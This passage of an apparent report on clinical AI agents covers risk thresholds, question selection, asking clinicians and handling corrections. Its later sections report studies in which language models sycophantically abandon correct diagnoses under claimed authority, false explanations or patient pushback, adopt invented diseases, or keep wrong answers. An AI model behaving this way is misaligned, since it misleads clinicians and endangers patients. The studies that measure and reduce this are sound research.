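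They then told two models that an error carried four times the penalty of a hand-over, so answering was the better choice only when accuracy was above 75%. GPT-5-mini's share of correct choices rose from 64.7% to 75.8%, and to 87.1% when it also reasoned for longer. Qwen3.5-9B barely improved with the penalties alone (62.0% to 63.9%), but reached 78.8% with extended reasoning. Training Qwen to write out the penalty calculation raised its score to almost 100%, but only when the prompt supplied the accuracy. Without that figure, it made one up and its score fell to about 84%. A clinical agent also lacks this figure, because nobody can tell it how accurate it is for an individual patient.

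Another option is to let the model estimate the risk and have ordinary software apply the threshold. The hospital can then inspect the rule and change it without retraining the model, but the result depends on how good the estimate is. Zheng and colleagues tuned a threshold on the stated confidence of five models, and this didn't improve any model's choices.

A rule that also searched the text for danger signs, contradictions and missing information worked better, reducing missed hand-overs from 32–97% to 12–24%. But the search relied on fixed phrases, and it failed on all 30 rewordings the researchers tried, such as "dyspnea" for "shortness of breath". It also falsely flagged a numb arm because it found the letters "arm" and "numb" in "pharmacy, lot number".

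Fixed rules are therefore safer as an addition to the model's judgment than as a replacement for it. For chest pain, the hospital could require a hand-over if either the model's estimated risk exceeds the limit or the record contains a listed danger sign. This would catch some patients whom one method alone would miss, but it would also lead to more unnecessary hand-overs. The hospital would have to count these extra hand-overs before deciding whether its clinicians could see everyone the agent sent them.

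## Choosing what to ask, whom to ask and when to stop

For most patients, several questions could change what the agent does next, so it must decide which to ask, who can answer them and when it has enough information to stop. Language models do this poorly when a developer simply tells them to ask questions.

### What happens when models ask freely

*MediQ* (Li, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024) turned medical exam questions into short consultations. The model started with the patient's age, sex and main complaint, and could question a simulated patient before choosing an answer. Models that could ask questions were on average 11.3% less accurate, in relative terms, than models that answered at once from the same initial facts. GPT-3.5, for example, scored 45.6% when it answered at once, 42.2% when it could ask questions and 55.8% when it had the full record.

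In most cases the models asked no questions. When GPT-3.5 did ask, it often repeated itself or asked about facts that weren't in the record, and these exchanges seem to have distracted it. Its accuracy rose by 5.7 percentage points when the researchers deleted the repeated questions and rewrote the conversation as an ordinary paragraph. Adding a confidence check before each answer helped more. The model wrote down its reasons, rated its confidence three times on a five-point scale, and asked another question if the average was too low. This raised GPT-3.5's accuracy to 50.2%, closing a little under half of the gap between its score without questions and its score with the full record.

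Current models ask questions, sometimes dozens, but often miss the ones that matter. *Hx2Dx* (Ravenda, Cesarini and colleagues, 2026) used simulated encounters built from 1,000 case reports in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each of seven models started from a one-sentence referral and had up to 50 turns to question the patient or request examinations and tests. In a second run, each model received the whole case at once. The table shows results for five of the seven models, counting partially correct diagnoses as correct.

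| Model | Whole case given | Own questions | GLM 5.3 Flash's questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 83.9% | 47.4% | 56.3% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 79.7% | 54.4% | 54.4% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 75.1% | 50.3% | 54.1% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 74.7% | 38.5% | 52.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 57.9% | 23.6% | 48.0% |

All seven models were 24.8 to 36.5 percentage points less accurate when they had to gather the evidence themselves. For the last column, the researchers gave the other models the questions, answers and test results that GLM 5.3 Flash had collected, without its diagnosis, and had them make their own. Llama 4 Scout's accuracy doubled, so its main weakness was in what it asked. Asking more would not have solved the problem, because GPT-6 Luna already used nearly all its 50 turns, and for most models the encounters that ended in a wrong diagnosis were slightly longer than the others.

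The gap may be smaller in ordinary practice, because the whole case includes results that can reveal the diagnosis, such as a biopsy, and the journal chooses unusual patients. The seven models also did not include any of the strongest current ones, so how much accuracy the best agents lose is unknown.

Models also misjudge how much information they are missing. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used problems with a known number of missing facts. The models nearly always noticed that something was missing. But on logic problems that lacked two facts, they underestimated the number about four times as often as they overestimated it, and they often stopped asking before they could be sure of the answer. *DiagTrace* (2026) tests questioning separately from diagnosis by telling the model the correct diagnosis at the start and scoring whether it can recover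 the evidence that led to it.

### Choosing the question that removes the most uncertainty

An agent can improve on free questioning by scoring each possible question before asking it. The usual score is expected information gain, which is based on entropy, the measure of spread applied earlier to repeated answers. Entropy is −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each diagnosis, and comes to 1.16 bits for the woman with chest pain. A question's expected information gain is the current entropy minus the average entropy after the answer, with each possible answer weighted by its probability.

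Suppose the agent can ask whether pressing on the chest reproduces the pain, and that it does in 90% of patients with muscle or rib pain and in 5% of the others. The alternative is the question about effort, to which 80% of patients with a coronary syndrome and 20% of the others would answer yes. (All these figures are illustrative.)

| Answer | Chance of this answer | Reflux | Muscle or rib pain | Coronary syndrome | Entropy |
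|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressing: yes | 22% | 16% | 82% | 2.3% | 0.78 |
| Pressing: no | 78% | 85% | 2.6% | 12% | 0.70 |
| Effort: yes | 26% | 54% | 15% | 31% | 1.42 |
| Effort: no | 74% | 76% | 22% | 2.7% | 0.92 |

The question about pressing leaves an average of 0.22 × 0.78 + 0.78 × 0.70 ≈ 0.72 bits of uncertainty, an information gain of about 0.44 bits. The question about effort leaves 1.05 bits, a gain of about 0.10. An agent that ranked questions by information gain would therefore ask about pressing.

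*MedClarify* (Wong, Heesen and colleagues, 2026) presents an agent that works largely in this way. At each turn, the agent lists five possible diagnoses with a confidence score for each. It then writes questions that could distinguish the leading diagnosis from each of the others, plus one to check for a disease not yet on the list. For every question, the language model estimates the differential twice, once assuming the patient says yes and once assuming she says no, and the agent asks the highest-scoring question. After the reply, it combines the new evidence with the earlier probabilities using Bayes' rule, so that earlier findings still count.

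Information gain makes up half of MedClarify's score. Another 35% rewards questions whose two answers lead to unrelated groups of diseases, and the last 15% rewards questions that keep several diagnoses under consideration. The agent simplifies the calculation by giving yes and no equal weight, however likely each is. This would give the effort question in the running case a gain of about −0.01, although true expected information gain cannot be negative. A developer who copies the method should weight the answers by their probabilities.

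The researchers tested MedClarify on 469 cases, using Llama 3.3-70B and hiding everything except the patient's demographics and main symptom. MedClarify's leading diagnosis was correct 26.9 percentage points more often than when the same model answered immediately, and 5.7 points more often than when the model asked questions without the scoring. Nearly four-fifths of the improvement came from asking questions at all. Wong and colleagues also credit the Bayesian updating with narrowing the differential faster, so the choice of questions may account for only part of the 5.7 points. In one of the three case collections, the advantage over unscored questions was 4.9 points with Llama and 2.3 with GPT-5.1.

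In one of their examples, a 50-year-old man had had severe pain in the lower chest for an hour. Without the scoring, the model asked ten questions, nearly all about the heart, lungs and blood vessels, and diagnosed acute coronary syndrome. MedClarify asked whether the pain spread to his back, whether he had vomited and whether he had been drinking alcohol, and correctly diagnosed acute pancreatitis, an inflammation of the pancreas.

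### Choosing the question that prevents the most harm

Information gain weighs all uncertainty equally, so telling reflux from a strained muscle counts as much as telling either from a heart attack, although the first distinction hardly affects what the woman needs today. The ranking changes once the agent considers the penalties from the running case, which are 100 for a missed coronary syndrome, 5 for a hand-over and 1 for a question. Under these penalties, the agent may treat her at home only if her coronary risk is below 5%.

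| First step | Information gain | If yes | If no | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about pressing | 0.44 bits | Risk 2.3%, treat at home | Risk 12%, hand over | 5.4 |
| Ask about effort | 0.10 bits | Risk 31%, hand over | Risk 2.7%, treat at home | 4.3 |
| Hand over now | none | | | 5 |

Asking about pressing has an expected loss of 1 + 0.22 × 2.3 + 0.78 × 5 ≈ 5.4, which is worse than handing her over without asking, because the most likely answer is no and the agent would then hand her over anyway. The effort question removes less than a quarter as much uncertainty, but it lets the agent treat 74% of such patients at home instead of 22%. If she answers yes to the effort question, the agent becomes less sure of the diagnosis (entropy rises from 1.16 to 1.42 bits), but the answer is still useful because it shows that she needs a clinician today.

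This result depends on the costs. With a 1% limit on coronary risk, the agent should hand her over without asking either question.

*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) turns this reasoning into a general rule. The value of a question is the expected result of the best action after the answer, minus the expected result of the best action now, and the agent asks only if this value exceeds the cost of asking. Before counting the cost of asking, the question about pressing lowers the woman's expected cost from 5 to 4.4, so it is worth 0.6. The question about effort lowers it from 5 to 3.3, so it is worth 1.7. Each question costs 1, so only the one about effort is worth asking.

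In the experiments, a language model estimated all the probabilities. The rule did at least as well as the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 combinations of task and penalty per question. One task, based on real chats between doctors and patients, was to identify which of 15 diseases a patient had. But a correct diagnosis earned the same reward whichever disease it was, so the test didn't show whether the method protects patients with the most dangerous diseases.

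Zhou and colleagues included that difference in their agent, CaRDI. It chooses questions to reduce an estimated loss with two equally weighted parts:

loss = ½ × (1 if the leading diagnosis is wrong, otherwise 0) + ½ × (weighted share of the correct differential left out)

Severe diseases count double in the second part of the loss. Suppose the correct differential for the woman is the three diagnoses with their current probabilities, and the agent puts reflux first but leaves out the coronary syndrome. It has omitted (2 × 0.10) ÷ (0.70 + 0.20 + 2 × 0.10) ≈ 18% of the weighted list, for a loss of 0.09. Putting the wrong diagnosis first would add 0.5. Even with the double weight, the penalty for leaving out a possible heart attack is small, and a hospital would probably want a larger one.

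Zhou and colleagues tested CaRDI on DDXPlus, a collection of synthetic patient records. Each of the 490 test cases had one of 49 diseases, and the agent started with the patient's age, sex and one symptom. With Llama-3.1-8B, CaRDI's leading diagnosis was right in 96.4% of cases after an average of 3.6 questions. The most accurate comparison method, which chose questions by information gain, was right in 87.4% after 4.0 questions. Among the 115 patients with a severe disease, the error rate was 3.3% for CaRDI and 8.7% for the comparison method.

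Part of CaRDI's advantage comes from its setup. It learned how often each symptom occurs in each disease from 100,000 records in the same collection, and the language model's own estimate had a weight of only 2% in the starting probabilities. A hospital is unlikely to have such clean figures for its own patients. CaRDI also returned about 15 diagnoses per patient, while ACTMED, the comparison method with the lowest loss, returned about four. A longer list leaves out fewer diagnoses, which helped make CaRDI's average loss about 85% lower than ACTMED's. When both methods could list only three diagnoses, CaRDI's loss was about 13% lower.

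The clearest comparison of the two aims changed only how CaRDI chose questions, using entropy instead of estimated loss. Accuracy was nearly the same (96.6% with entropy and 96.4% with loss), but the share of patients whose list left out at least one severe alternative was 39.0% with entropy and 29.9% with loss. The double weight for severe diseases contributed little to this reduction, since the share was still only 30.7% when all diseases counted equally.

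In another experiment, each version could ask only one question. The version that chose by loss ranked the right diagnosis first about three percentage points more often than the version that chose by entropy, although the average entropy after the answer was practically the same. For one patient, whose cough was caused by a viral throat infection, the entropy version asked about pain, which reduced the uncertainty but left the wrong diagnosis in first place. The loss version asked about sweating, which slightly increased the uncertainty but put the right diagnosis first.

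### When to stop asking

The simplest stopping rule is a confidence threshold. MedClarify stops when its confidence in the leading diagnosis passes 97%, when that diagnosis is more than 85 percentage points ahead of the next, or after ten questions. It asked an average of 8.96 questions per case, so the ten-question limit probably ended many interviews.

A confidence threshold doesn't reflect which other diagnoses remain possible. An agent that is 97% sure of reflux might assign the other 3% to a heart attack, which is too high for doctors who aim to miss fewer than 1%. But an agent that assigns 60% to reflux and 40% to a strained muscle could safely stop asking questions, because neither needs urgent care. The threshold also works only if the agent's confidence is well calibrated.

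Under a rule based on costs, the agent stops when no remaining question is worth more than it costs. Suppose the woman says that her pain does not come on with effort, so her coronary risk falls to 2.7%. Asking about pressing would still remove about 0.46 bits of uncertainty, and an agent that wanted to be surer of its diagnosis would ask. But a yes would lower the risk to 0.6% and a no would raise it only to 3.4%. Both are below 5%, so the agent would treat her at home in either case and should stop. (This assumes that, for a given diagnosis, one answer doesn't affect the other.)

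An agent that looks only one question ahead can stop too early, because two answers together may change the plan when neither would alone. CaRDI therefore plans up to two questions ahead. It compares the estimated loss of stopping now with the expected loss after further questions, plus 0.02 for each question. It also corrects its estimates with conformal calibration. Without that correction, it stopped after 3.3 questions instead of 3.6, and its average loss rose from 0.059 to 0.073.

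Every agent also needs a limit on the number of questions and a plan for what to do when it reaches that limit. *INFOGATHERER* (2026) describes an agent that combines passages from medical textbooks with the user's answers and abstains if it is still unsure when its turns run out. In a clinic, an agent that abstains has to hand over both the patient and her answers, so that nobody asks her the same questions again.

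### What simulated patients leave out

All these results come from simulated patients or stored records, which mostly make the agent's work easier than real patients would. MedClarify's simulated patient is another language model with the complete case file, including laboratory and imaging results, so the agent can ask "the patient" what a scan showed. In one test, the researchers hid only the imaging results, and MedClarify's questions raised accuracy by 23.7 percentage points over answering immediately. A real patient could seldom provide such a finding, so an agent would have to order the scan or look for its result in the record.

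Real patients also give answers that don't fit the choices. The woman with chest pain may say it sometimes hurts on the stairs, but she was also carrying shopping. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated patients give clear answers, which may make MedClarify look better than it would be in practice. Simulated patients also don't get tired or frightened, so they answer the tenth question as carefully as the first.

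The simulations are harder than practice in one respect. The patients in Ravenda and colleagues' test answer only what the model asks, while a real patient may mention an important fact without being asked. An agent could benefit from this by starting with an open question, such as "What has been happening?" The test also excluded people who couldn't speak for themselves, so an agent that questions their relatives would need separate testing.

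### Choosing whom to ask

The agent should look in the record before it asks anyone, because a search takes nobody's time. *A knowledge-guided agentic framework for mitigating patient-context ambiguity in health queries* (2026) proposes this order as future work. The agent would first search the health record and any connected devices, within the patient's privacy preferences, and would ask the patient only if none of these had the answer.

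But records can be wrong or out of date. If an old entry would change the plan, the agent should check it. It could ask the woman, "Your record lists ibuprofen. Do you still take it?" This is easier for her than listing all her medicines, though she may then forget to mention one that isn't in the record.

| What the agent needs to know | Where to look or whom to ask first |
|---|---|
| Earlier ECGs, test results, past diagnoses | The record |
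| Whether the pain comes on with effort | The patient |
| Whether she still takes a listed medicine | The patient, after checking the record |
| Whether pressing on the chest reproduces the pain | A clinician who examines her |
| Whether the aim today is to exclude a heart problem or adjust her reflux treatment | The clinician |
| What an unclear order means | The clinician who wrote it |

The agent could ask the woman to press on her own chest, but she may not know where to press or how hard. The 90% and 5% in the running case would then probably not apply, and the agent would learn less from her answer.

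Clinicians are the right people to ask about their own instructions. *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (2026) describes an agent that works outside patient care, building image-analysis software for clinicians. One clinician wanted software to outline the pelvic bones, but the available images had labels only for the femoral heads, the balls of the hip joints. The agent pointed out the mismatch and helped the clinician narrow the task to the femoral heads. An agent that finds a conflict in a clinical order can likewise describe the conflict, offer a workable alternative and leave the decision to the clinician.

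An agent can also ask for the clinician's opinion of the case. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) uses a prompt that instructs a model to ask inexperienced clinicians whether they want to share their assessment, and to wait for a reply before analysing the case. As the title indicates, this input can make the model's advice better or worse, so the agent should save its own differential before it reads the clinician's.

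### Asking a busy clinician

Clinicians are already interrupted often. *Failure to demonstrate effects of interruptions on diagnostic reasoning* cites averages of 9.7 interruptions an hour for emergency physicians and 3.9 for primary-care physicians. Rates vary with the setting and how researchers count. In *Emergency department physicians' distribution of time in the fast paced-workflow*, observers recorded only 4.0 an hour, while *Workflow interruption and nurses' mental workload in electronic health record tasks* reports about 14 an hour for nurses using electronic health records.

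If a primary-care doctor sees 30 patients in eight hours and an agent interrupts her twice per patient to ask a question, that adds 7.5 interruptions an hour to the average of 3.9, nearly tripling the total.

It is less clear how much harm interruptions do. Patient Safety Solutions' *Patient Safety Tip of the Week* describes a study in which Johanna Westbrook and colleagues shadowed 36 emergency physicians for 120 hours while a pharmacist checked their prescriptions. The physicians made more prescribing errors when they were interrupted or multitasking. The study was observational, so busy or difficult periods could have caused both the interruptions and some of the errors.

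Experiments on diagnosis have found less harm. The three experiments in *Failure to demonstrate effects of interruptions on diagnostic reasoning* found no effect. In *Accuracy Screening for ST Elevation Myocardial Infarction in a Task-switching Simulation*, emergency physicians had to stop listening to a medical student to read an ECG for signs of a heart attack. Switching tasks had no measurable effect on how accurately they read it. This suggests that a clinician can correctly answer an agent's short question in the middle of other work, but it doesn't show how the interruption affects that work. *Distraction-Related Phenomena in Emergency Department Work*, a review of earlier studies, links interruptions to heavier mental workload and delayed tasks, but only one of the studies it covers reported more task errors.

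The main reason to ask clinicians few questions is therefore to save their time and attention. When the agent decides whether to ask, it should treat a question to a clinician as a greater burden than one to the patient. If the clinician would have to open the chart and read the whole case to answer, the question takes nearly as much work as a hand-over, and the agent might as well hand the patient over.

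#### Wording

Suppose the clinician has read the agent's summary between two appointments and typed "bloods today, then review". The agent doesn't know whether she wants a troponin test, and she hasn't mentioned an ECG. Here is a poor question:

> Several causes could still explain the patient's presentation. Do you have any other information or preferences that would help clarify the next steps?

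She would have to reread the case to find out what the agent needs, and then type an answer. A better question would be:

> This 55-year-old woman has had chest pain for two days. You asked for "bloods today".
>
> Do you also want troponin and an ECG?
>
> Yes, both / No, routine bloods only / I will call her first
>
> Her risk of acute coronary syndrome is 10%, and neither test is on order.
>
> If you don't answer by 11:00, the duty doctor will receive this case.

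In the second version, the agent identifies the patient, quotes the unclear words and asks for one decision. The clinician can answer with one click, and the line about risk explains why the decision matters. "I will call her first" is included because the clinician may want something the agent hasn't thought of.

Closed questions like this also make it easier for the agent to work out the consequences of each answer in advance, which is why Dong and colleagues restrict their agent to yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions. But a closed question can force a false choice, so it needs an option such as "not sure" or "neither". A patient's honest answer is often "sometimes", which the agent should treat as weak evidence rather than as a yes or no.

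#### Grouping and timing

Agents may need to group questions differently for patients and clinicians. In Huang and colleagues' logic and gene-regulation problems, models often gathered more of the missing facts when they spread the same number of questions over several turns, because each answer could guide the next question. On tasks built from clinical guidelines, models gave fewer correct answers when they asked the right questions in the wrong order, even if they eventually collected all the information they needed. An agent should therefore usually ask a patient one question at a time, starting with the one that determines which others are relevant.

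Every extra turn interrupts the clinician again, so the agent should hold its non-urgent questions about a patient and ask them together. But if the answer to one question could make others unnecessary, the agent should ask that question first and hold the rest until the clinician replies.

A good time to ask is when the clinician opens the patient's chart, since she is about to think about that patient anyway. The agent should avoid asking while she is writing a prescription for another patient. But if a delay could harm the patient, as with a question about troponin for possible heart pain, the agent has to interrupt whatever she is doing.

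#### When nobody answers

Before the agent sends a question, it should decide what it will do if no one answers, and the clinician should be able to see that decision. The default has to be safe for the patient, even if the agent thinks another action is more likely to be right. For the woman with chest pain, if no one has answered by 11:00, the case goes to the duty doctor, and until then the agent doesn't tell her to stay at home. The agent shouldn't treat silence as approval, because the clinician may not have seen the question.

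The deadline for answering a question depends on how quickly the patient could come to harm. A question about the dose of a long-term reflux tablet could wait until the next day, and the dose could stay the same if nobody answers. If many questions reach their deadline unanswered, the agent is asking too often, asking at the wrong time or asking the wrong person.

Little direct evidence supports these rules. The experiments on choosing questions used simulated patients or stored facts, and the studies of interruptions mostly involved colleagues, patients and ordinary clinical tasks. None tested how working clinicians respond to a clinical agent's questions, or compared different wordings, groupings or deadlines. A hospital can begin to fill that gap by recording how long each reply takes and whether it changed what the agent did. It can then remove questions whose answers almost never change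 the agent's actions.

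## Responding when a clinician disagrees

Suppose the clinician strikes out the ECG and troponin test for the woman with chest pain and gives no reason. The patient may have refused to come in, or the clinician may have already done the ECG, think the pain isn't cardiac, or simply want the orders removed. Each reason calls for a different response, so if the record doesn't show which one applies, the agent should ask the clinician to pick one before changing anything else.

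### Four kinds of correction

| Example | Kind of correction | What happens to the differential | What happens to the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Her troponin this morning was normal" | A new fact | The agent recalculates it | The agent revises every part that used the old risk |
| "This isn't cardiac" | A different reading of the same facts | It moves as far as the clinician's judgement justifies | It changes if the new risk crosses a limit |
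| "She won't come in today" | A preference or goal of the patient | It stays the same | The agent looks for a plan she will accept |
| "Cancel the tests" | An order | It stays the same | The agent cancels them and states its concern once |

The last two rows are easy to get wrong. A patient's refusal to come in isn't evidence about her heart, so an agent that lowered her coronary risk because she declined the tests would understate that risk. The agent should keep the risk at 10%, check that somebody has told her about it, and offer an alternative such as the first appointment tomorrow. An order doesn't change the risk either, but the agent should immediately obey an order to stop, whatever its estimate.

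A clinician's message can contain both an order and a factual claim, as in "Cancel the tests, she had all this last month." The agent should cancel the tests and look for last month's results. If it finds none, it should tell the clinician, because the order may rest on a mistake.

With a new fact, the agent first restates it precisely, for example "troponin normal, taken today at 9:10". The clinician can then notice if the agent has picked up last year's result or another patient's. Next the agent recalculates the differential and goes through everything that depended on the old one. For the woman with chest pain, that includes the outstanding troponin order, the ECG, the draft message asking her to come in for blood tests, and the deadline for passing her case to the duty doctor. An agent that updates only the diagnosis leaves a record that contradicts itself. It then shows what changed:

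> Troponin normal, taken today at 9:10 (entered by you)
>
> Acute coronary syndrome: was 10%, now 1.1%
>
> Removed: troponin test. Rewritten: message to the patient. Kept: ECG today
>
> Still unclear: whether the pain starts with effort

If the clinician and the agent still disagree, the record should contain both views, such as "Agent advised an ECG, coronary risk 3.4%. Clinician judged the pain non-cardiac and cancelled it." The duty doctor who sees the woman that night needs to know that somebody considered a cardiac cause and why they ruled it out. The hospital can also use these entries to improve the agent.

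Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, quote an agent that did only part of this. The agent, built on GPT-4, had said that a patient had a fever, and a clinician pointed out that the case description didn't mention one. The agent thanked her and correctly said that the patient felt feverish but had a temperature of 99.6 °F (37.6 °C), which is not technically a fever. It added that the distinction "refines our interpretation of the systemic symptoms" but didn't name any diagnosis that had become more or less likely.

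### How far a correction should move the estimate

*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) uses Bayes' rule to judge whether a model was right to change its answer. The paper notes that the probabilities this requires are usually unknown in a conversation, so the figures below are illustrative ones for the running case. Suppose the troponin test is normal in 10% of patients with a coronary syndrome and in 98% of those without one. Suppose the clinician judges the pain "not cardiac" in 30% of patients with a coronary syndrome and in 95% of those without one. Among 1,000 patients like this woman, 100 have the syndrome.

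| Correction | With coronary syndrome | Without | Coronary risk afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal troponin | 10 | 882 | 10 ÷ 892 ≈ 1.1% |
| "Not cardiac" | 30 | 855 | 30 ÷ 885 ≈ 3.4% |

An agent that simply agreed with the clinician would treat the risk as zero and drop its concern for all 885 patients, including the 30 with a coronary syndrome. But if it ignored her, it would leave the risk at 10%, about three times too high, and keep pressing for tests she has good reason to doubt. Her judgement may draw on things she has seen or heard, so it counts as evidence even when she doesn't explain it.

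The agent's next step depends on the hospital's limit. If the limit is 5%, either correction lowers the risk enough for treatment at home, so the agent can withdraw its objection. If the limit is 1%, neither correction does, and the agent should still recommend an ECG.

The result also depends on how accurate the clinician is. If she said "not cardiac" in 60% of coronary cases instead of 30%, the risk would fall only to 6.6%. Few hospitals know these rates for their clinicians, so the agent should treat the change in risk as a rough estimate.

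The agent also has to avoid counting the same evidence twice. If the clinician says "not cardiac" because the pain is burning and the patient has had reflux for years, the agent has already used both facts, so the risk should fall by less than the table shows. The most useful follow-up is therefore to ask the clinician what she knows that isn't in the record. If she replies that the patient had the same pain last year and a normal stress test, the agent has a new fact it can look up.

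For the same reason, repeating an opinion adds no evidence. An agent that applied the calculation every time the clinician wrote "not cardiac" would lower the risk to 3.4%, then 1.1%, then 0.35%, so writing it twice would count as much as a normal blood test.

A hospital can check whether its agent gives clinicians' opinions too much weight. *BASIL* (2025) measures how far a user's opinion shifts a model's estimate in log odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability. On this scale, the same evidence causes the same shift whatever the starting risk. The normal troponin should shift the estimate by −2.28 and the clinician's judgement by −1.15, about half as much. If the clinician's judgement shifts the agent's estimate more than the troponin result does, the agent is deferring too readily.

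### Models that give up correct answers

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with its user even when this makes its answers less accurate. In a typical experiment, the model first gives a correct answer. The user then objects without adding new evidence about the patient, and the researchers count how often the model changes its answer.

In *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making*, Zhu, Pan and colleagues (2026) also tested objections to wrong answers. After GPT-4o answered 308 multiple-choice cases, they sent it a message saying that it was wrong and naming another answer. Some versions also cited the sender's professional authority, gave an explanation or did both.

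| Added to the objection | Gave up a correct answer | Corrected a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.2% | 19.6% |
| Authority | 3.8% | 28.3% |
| An explanation | 31.2% | 93.5% |
| Both | 38.7% | 97.8% |

GPT-4o usually kept its answer if an objection came without an explanation, even when the objection was correct. With an explanation, it accepted nearly all the valid corrections but also almost a third of the false ones. The false explanations were unusually good because the researchers had GPT-4o write a detailed case for each wrong answer, so a clinician's one-line reason might have less effect.

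Whether this behaviour does harm overall depends on how often clinicians are right when they object. Based on the figures in the third row, GPT-4o would become more accurate if more than about 25% of explained objections were correct. Always giving in would improve accuracy further only if more than about 91% were correct. A hospital can estimate the actual percentage by reviewing a sample of disagreements in which the patient's diagnosis later became clear.

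GPT-4o gave up correct answers more often when several physicians disagreed with it than when one did. It gave up 1.4% of its correct answers when a single physician proposed a wrong one, and 22.0% when three physicians agreed on a wrong one. A statement that the current guideline supported GPT-4o's original answer cut the latter figure to 0.7%, although GPT-4o was not given the guideline itself. A false statement about a guideline might be just as effective at making it keep a wrong answer, so the agent should retrieve and read the guideline.

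#### Authority and repetition

*When Correct Beliefs Collapse* (Xiao, Tian and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher rates, after putting nine models through three rounds of increasing pressure on 800 medical questions. GPT-4o abandoned 16.2% of its correct answers when the user only kept asking it to check. It abandoned 58.1% when the user presented the wrong answer as the safer choice, 63.1% when the user offered a plausible but false physiological argument, and 96.2% when the user posed as the "Chief of Medicine".

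This last figure is hard to reconcile with Zhu and colleagues' results for the same model. In one of their tests, a senior physician told GPT-4o ten times that it was wrong, and it changed its answer at some point in only 8.3% of cases. The wording of the pressure evidently has a large effect. A published rate is therefore a poor guide to how an agent will respond to a particular hospital's staff, and the hospital should test the agent with messages its own clinicians have written.

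Findings also differ on whose objections models accept most readily. In Zhu and colleagues' single-message tests, Claude Sonnet 5 adopted the sender's answer in 3.5% of disagreements with a medical student and 14.4% of those with a specialist. Ping, Çarık and colleagues (2026), in *Why LLMs Give In*, likewise found that the odds of a model giving in were 2.62 times as high for someone claiming to be a physician as for a layperson. But *Evaluating Sycophancy in Frontier Models Using Persona-Driven Challenge*, which tested five models including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, found that the medical student was the most persuasive of nine characters. Models gave in to the student 19.3% of the time, compared with 7.1% overall.

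A specialist's judgement may well deserve more weight than a student's, but the weight should depend on how often such judgements prove right. Designers could remove names and titles before the model assesses the clinician's reasons, and have separate software apply the weight. None of these experiments tested that arrangement.

Ping and colleagues ran 1.2 million trials on five open models, using 500 general health questions. The models endorsed a false claim more often when it challenged a correct answer they had already given (7.0% of trials) than when it came with the question (2.5%). The rate after a challenge ranged from 0.4% for GPT-OSS-120B to 14.1% for a version of DeepSeek-R1.

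Fake citations reduced the rate at which the models gave in to a challenge from 8.7% with no source to 5.7% with several. This seems to contradict the effect of explanations on GPT-4o. The reason may be that a citation prompts the model to examine the source, whereas an explanation gives it reasoning about the case that it can adopt.

#### When the patient objects

An agent that also talks to patients will meet objections from them. In *The Patient Is Always Right?* (Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues, 2026), a simulated patient disputed the diagnoses of nine models over three turns, in 1,391 cases. The patient added no symptoms or test results. When the patient expressed mild doubt without suggesting another diagnosis, the models changed their leading diagnosis in 65.0% of conversations on average.

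When a patient named a disease, it was often less disruptive than when they simply disagreed, but many models accepted even an invented disease. Gemma-3-27B made the fictional disease its leading diagnosis in 50.0% of conversations, GPT-5.6 Luna in 2.8% and Claude Sonnet 5 in none. But when the patient proposed a real disease close to the right one, Claude Sonnet 5 changed its leading diagnosis 29.5% of the time and GPT-5.6 Luna 41.5%.

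Some of those changes did no harm, because the model's first diagnosis was wrong too. But on the exam-based cases, where models' first diagnoses are usually right, a close but wrong suggestion lowered every model's accuracy by at least 11 percentage points. The researchers had turned off the models' extended reasoning, so the rates may differ with it on.

### Models that keep wrong answers

When challenged, the same model can abandon correct answers too easily and still keep wrong ones. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *The Doctor Will Agree With You Now*, challenged ten models four times on each of 1,000 research questions whose answer was "yes", "no" or "maybe". GPT-5 changed 88.4% of its correct answers but only 68.4% of its wrong ones. Most of the other models showed the same pattern. The exception, Claude Sonnet 4.5, changed wrong answers more often than correct ones, though it changed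 most of both.

A model's wrong diagnosis often stays wrong after the model learns a new fact. *From Hindsight to Foresight* (2026) followed 181 cases in which a model gathered evidence and restated its diagnosis six times. Of the 630 steps that began with a wrong diagnosis, 330 brought a new fact, and the diagnosis was still wrong after 272 of them. It was also still wrong after all 300 steps without a new fact. Some of the new facts were probably too weak to justify a change, so 272 is an upper limit on the number of failures.

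A model's own earlier estimate can also keep it from revising its judgment enough. Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, had models repeatedly estimate the risk that an intensive-care patient would need a ventilator within 24 hours. In one test, they kept the patient's data fixed and changed only the previous estimate supplied to the model, Qwen3-8B. Raising it from 10% to 90% raised the new estimate by 26 percentage points. The researchers had made up these previous estimates. Some influence would be reasonable if a previous estimate contained information missing from the current data.

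Qwen3-8B also responded more strongly to signs of deterioration than to signs of improvement. When Zeng and Zhang altered the patient's breathing measurements, a large deterioration raised the estimated risk by 45 points on average, while a matching improvement lowered it by 26. Part of the difference arose because many estimates had more room to rise than to fall, but a gap remained after the researchers adjusted for this. If a clinical agent behaved the same way, a clinician reporting a reassuring result would change its estimate less than one reporting an alarming result.

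The model was small and predicted ventilation barely better than chance, so the exact figures may not apply to a stronger agent. But showing the previous estimate increased the average error in all eight models tested, by 0.4 to 3.6 points.

### What reduced the two failures

Instructions in the prompt have had mixed results. Xiao and colleagues told models to put evidence above agreement with the user. After three rounds of pressure, Qwen3-4B abandoned 5.1% of its correct answers, down from 19.6% without the instruction, but Llama-3.1-8B still abandoned 92.0%, down from 98.5%. Zeng and Zhang warned Qwen3-8B that its earlier assessment might be wrong or out of date. The warning reduced the influence of that assessment but slightly increased the average error.

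When Ping and colleagues put the verified answer in the models' instructions, the share of challenges the models gave in to fell only from 7.8% to 6.3%. An agent that retrieves the correct guideline may therefore still abandon it when a clinician objects.

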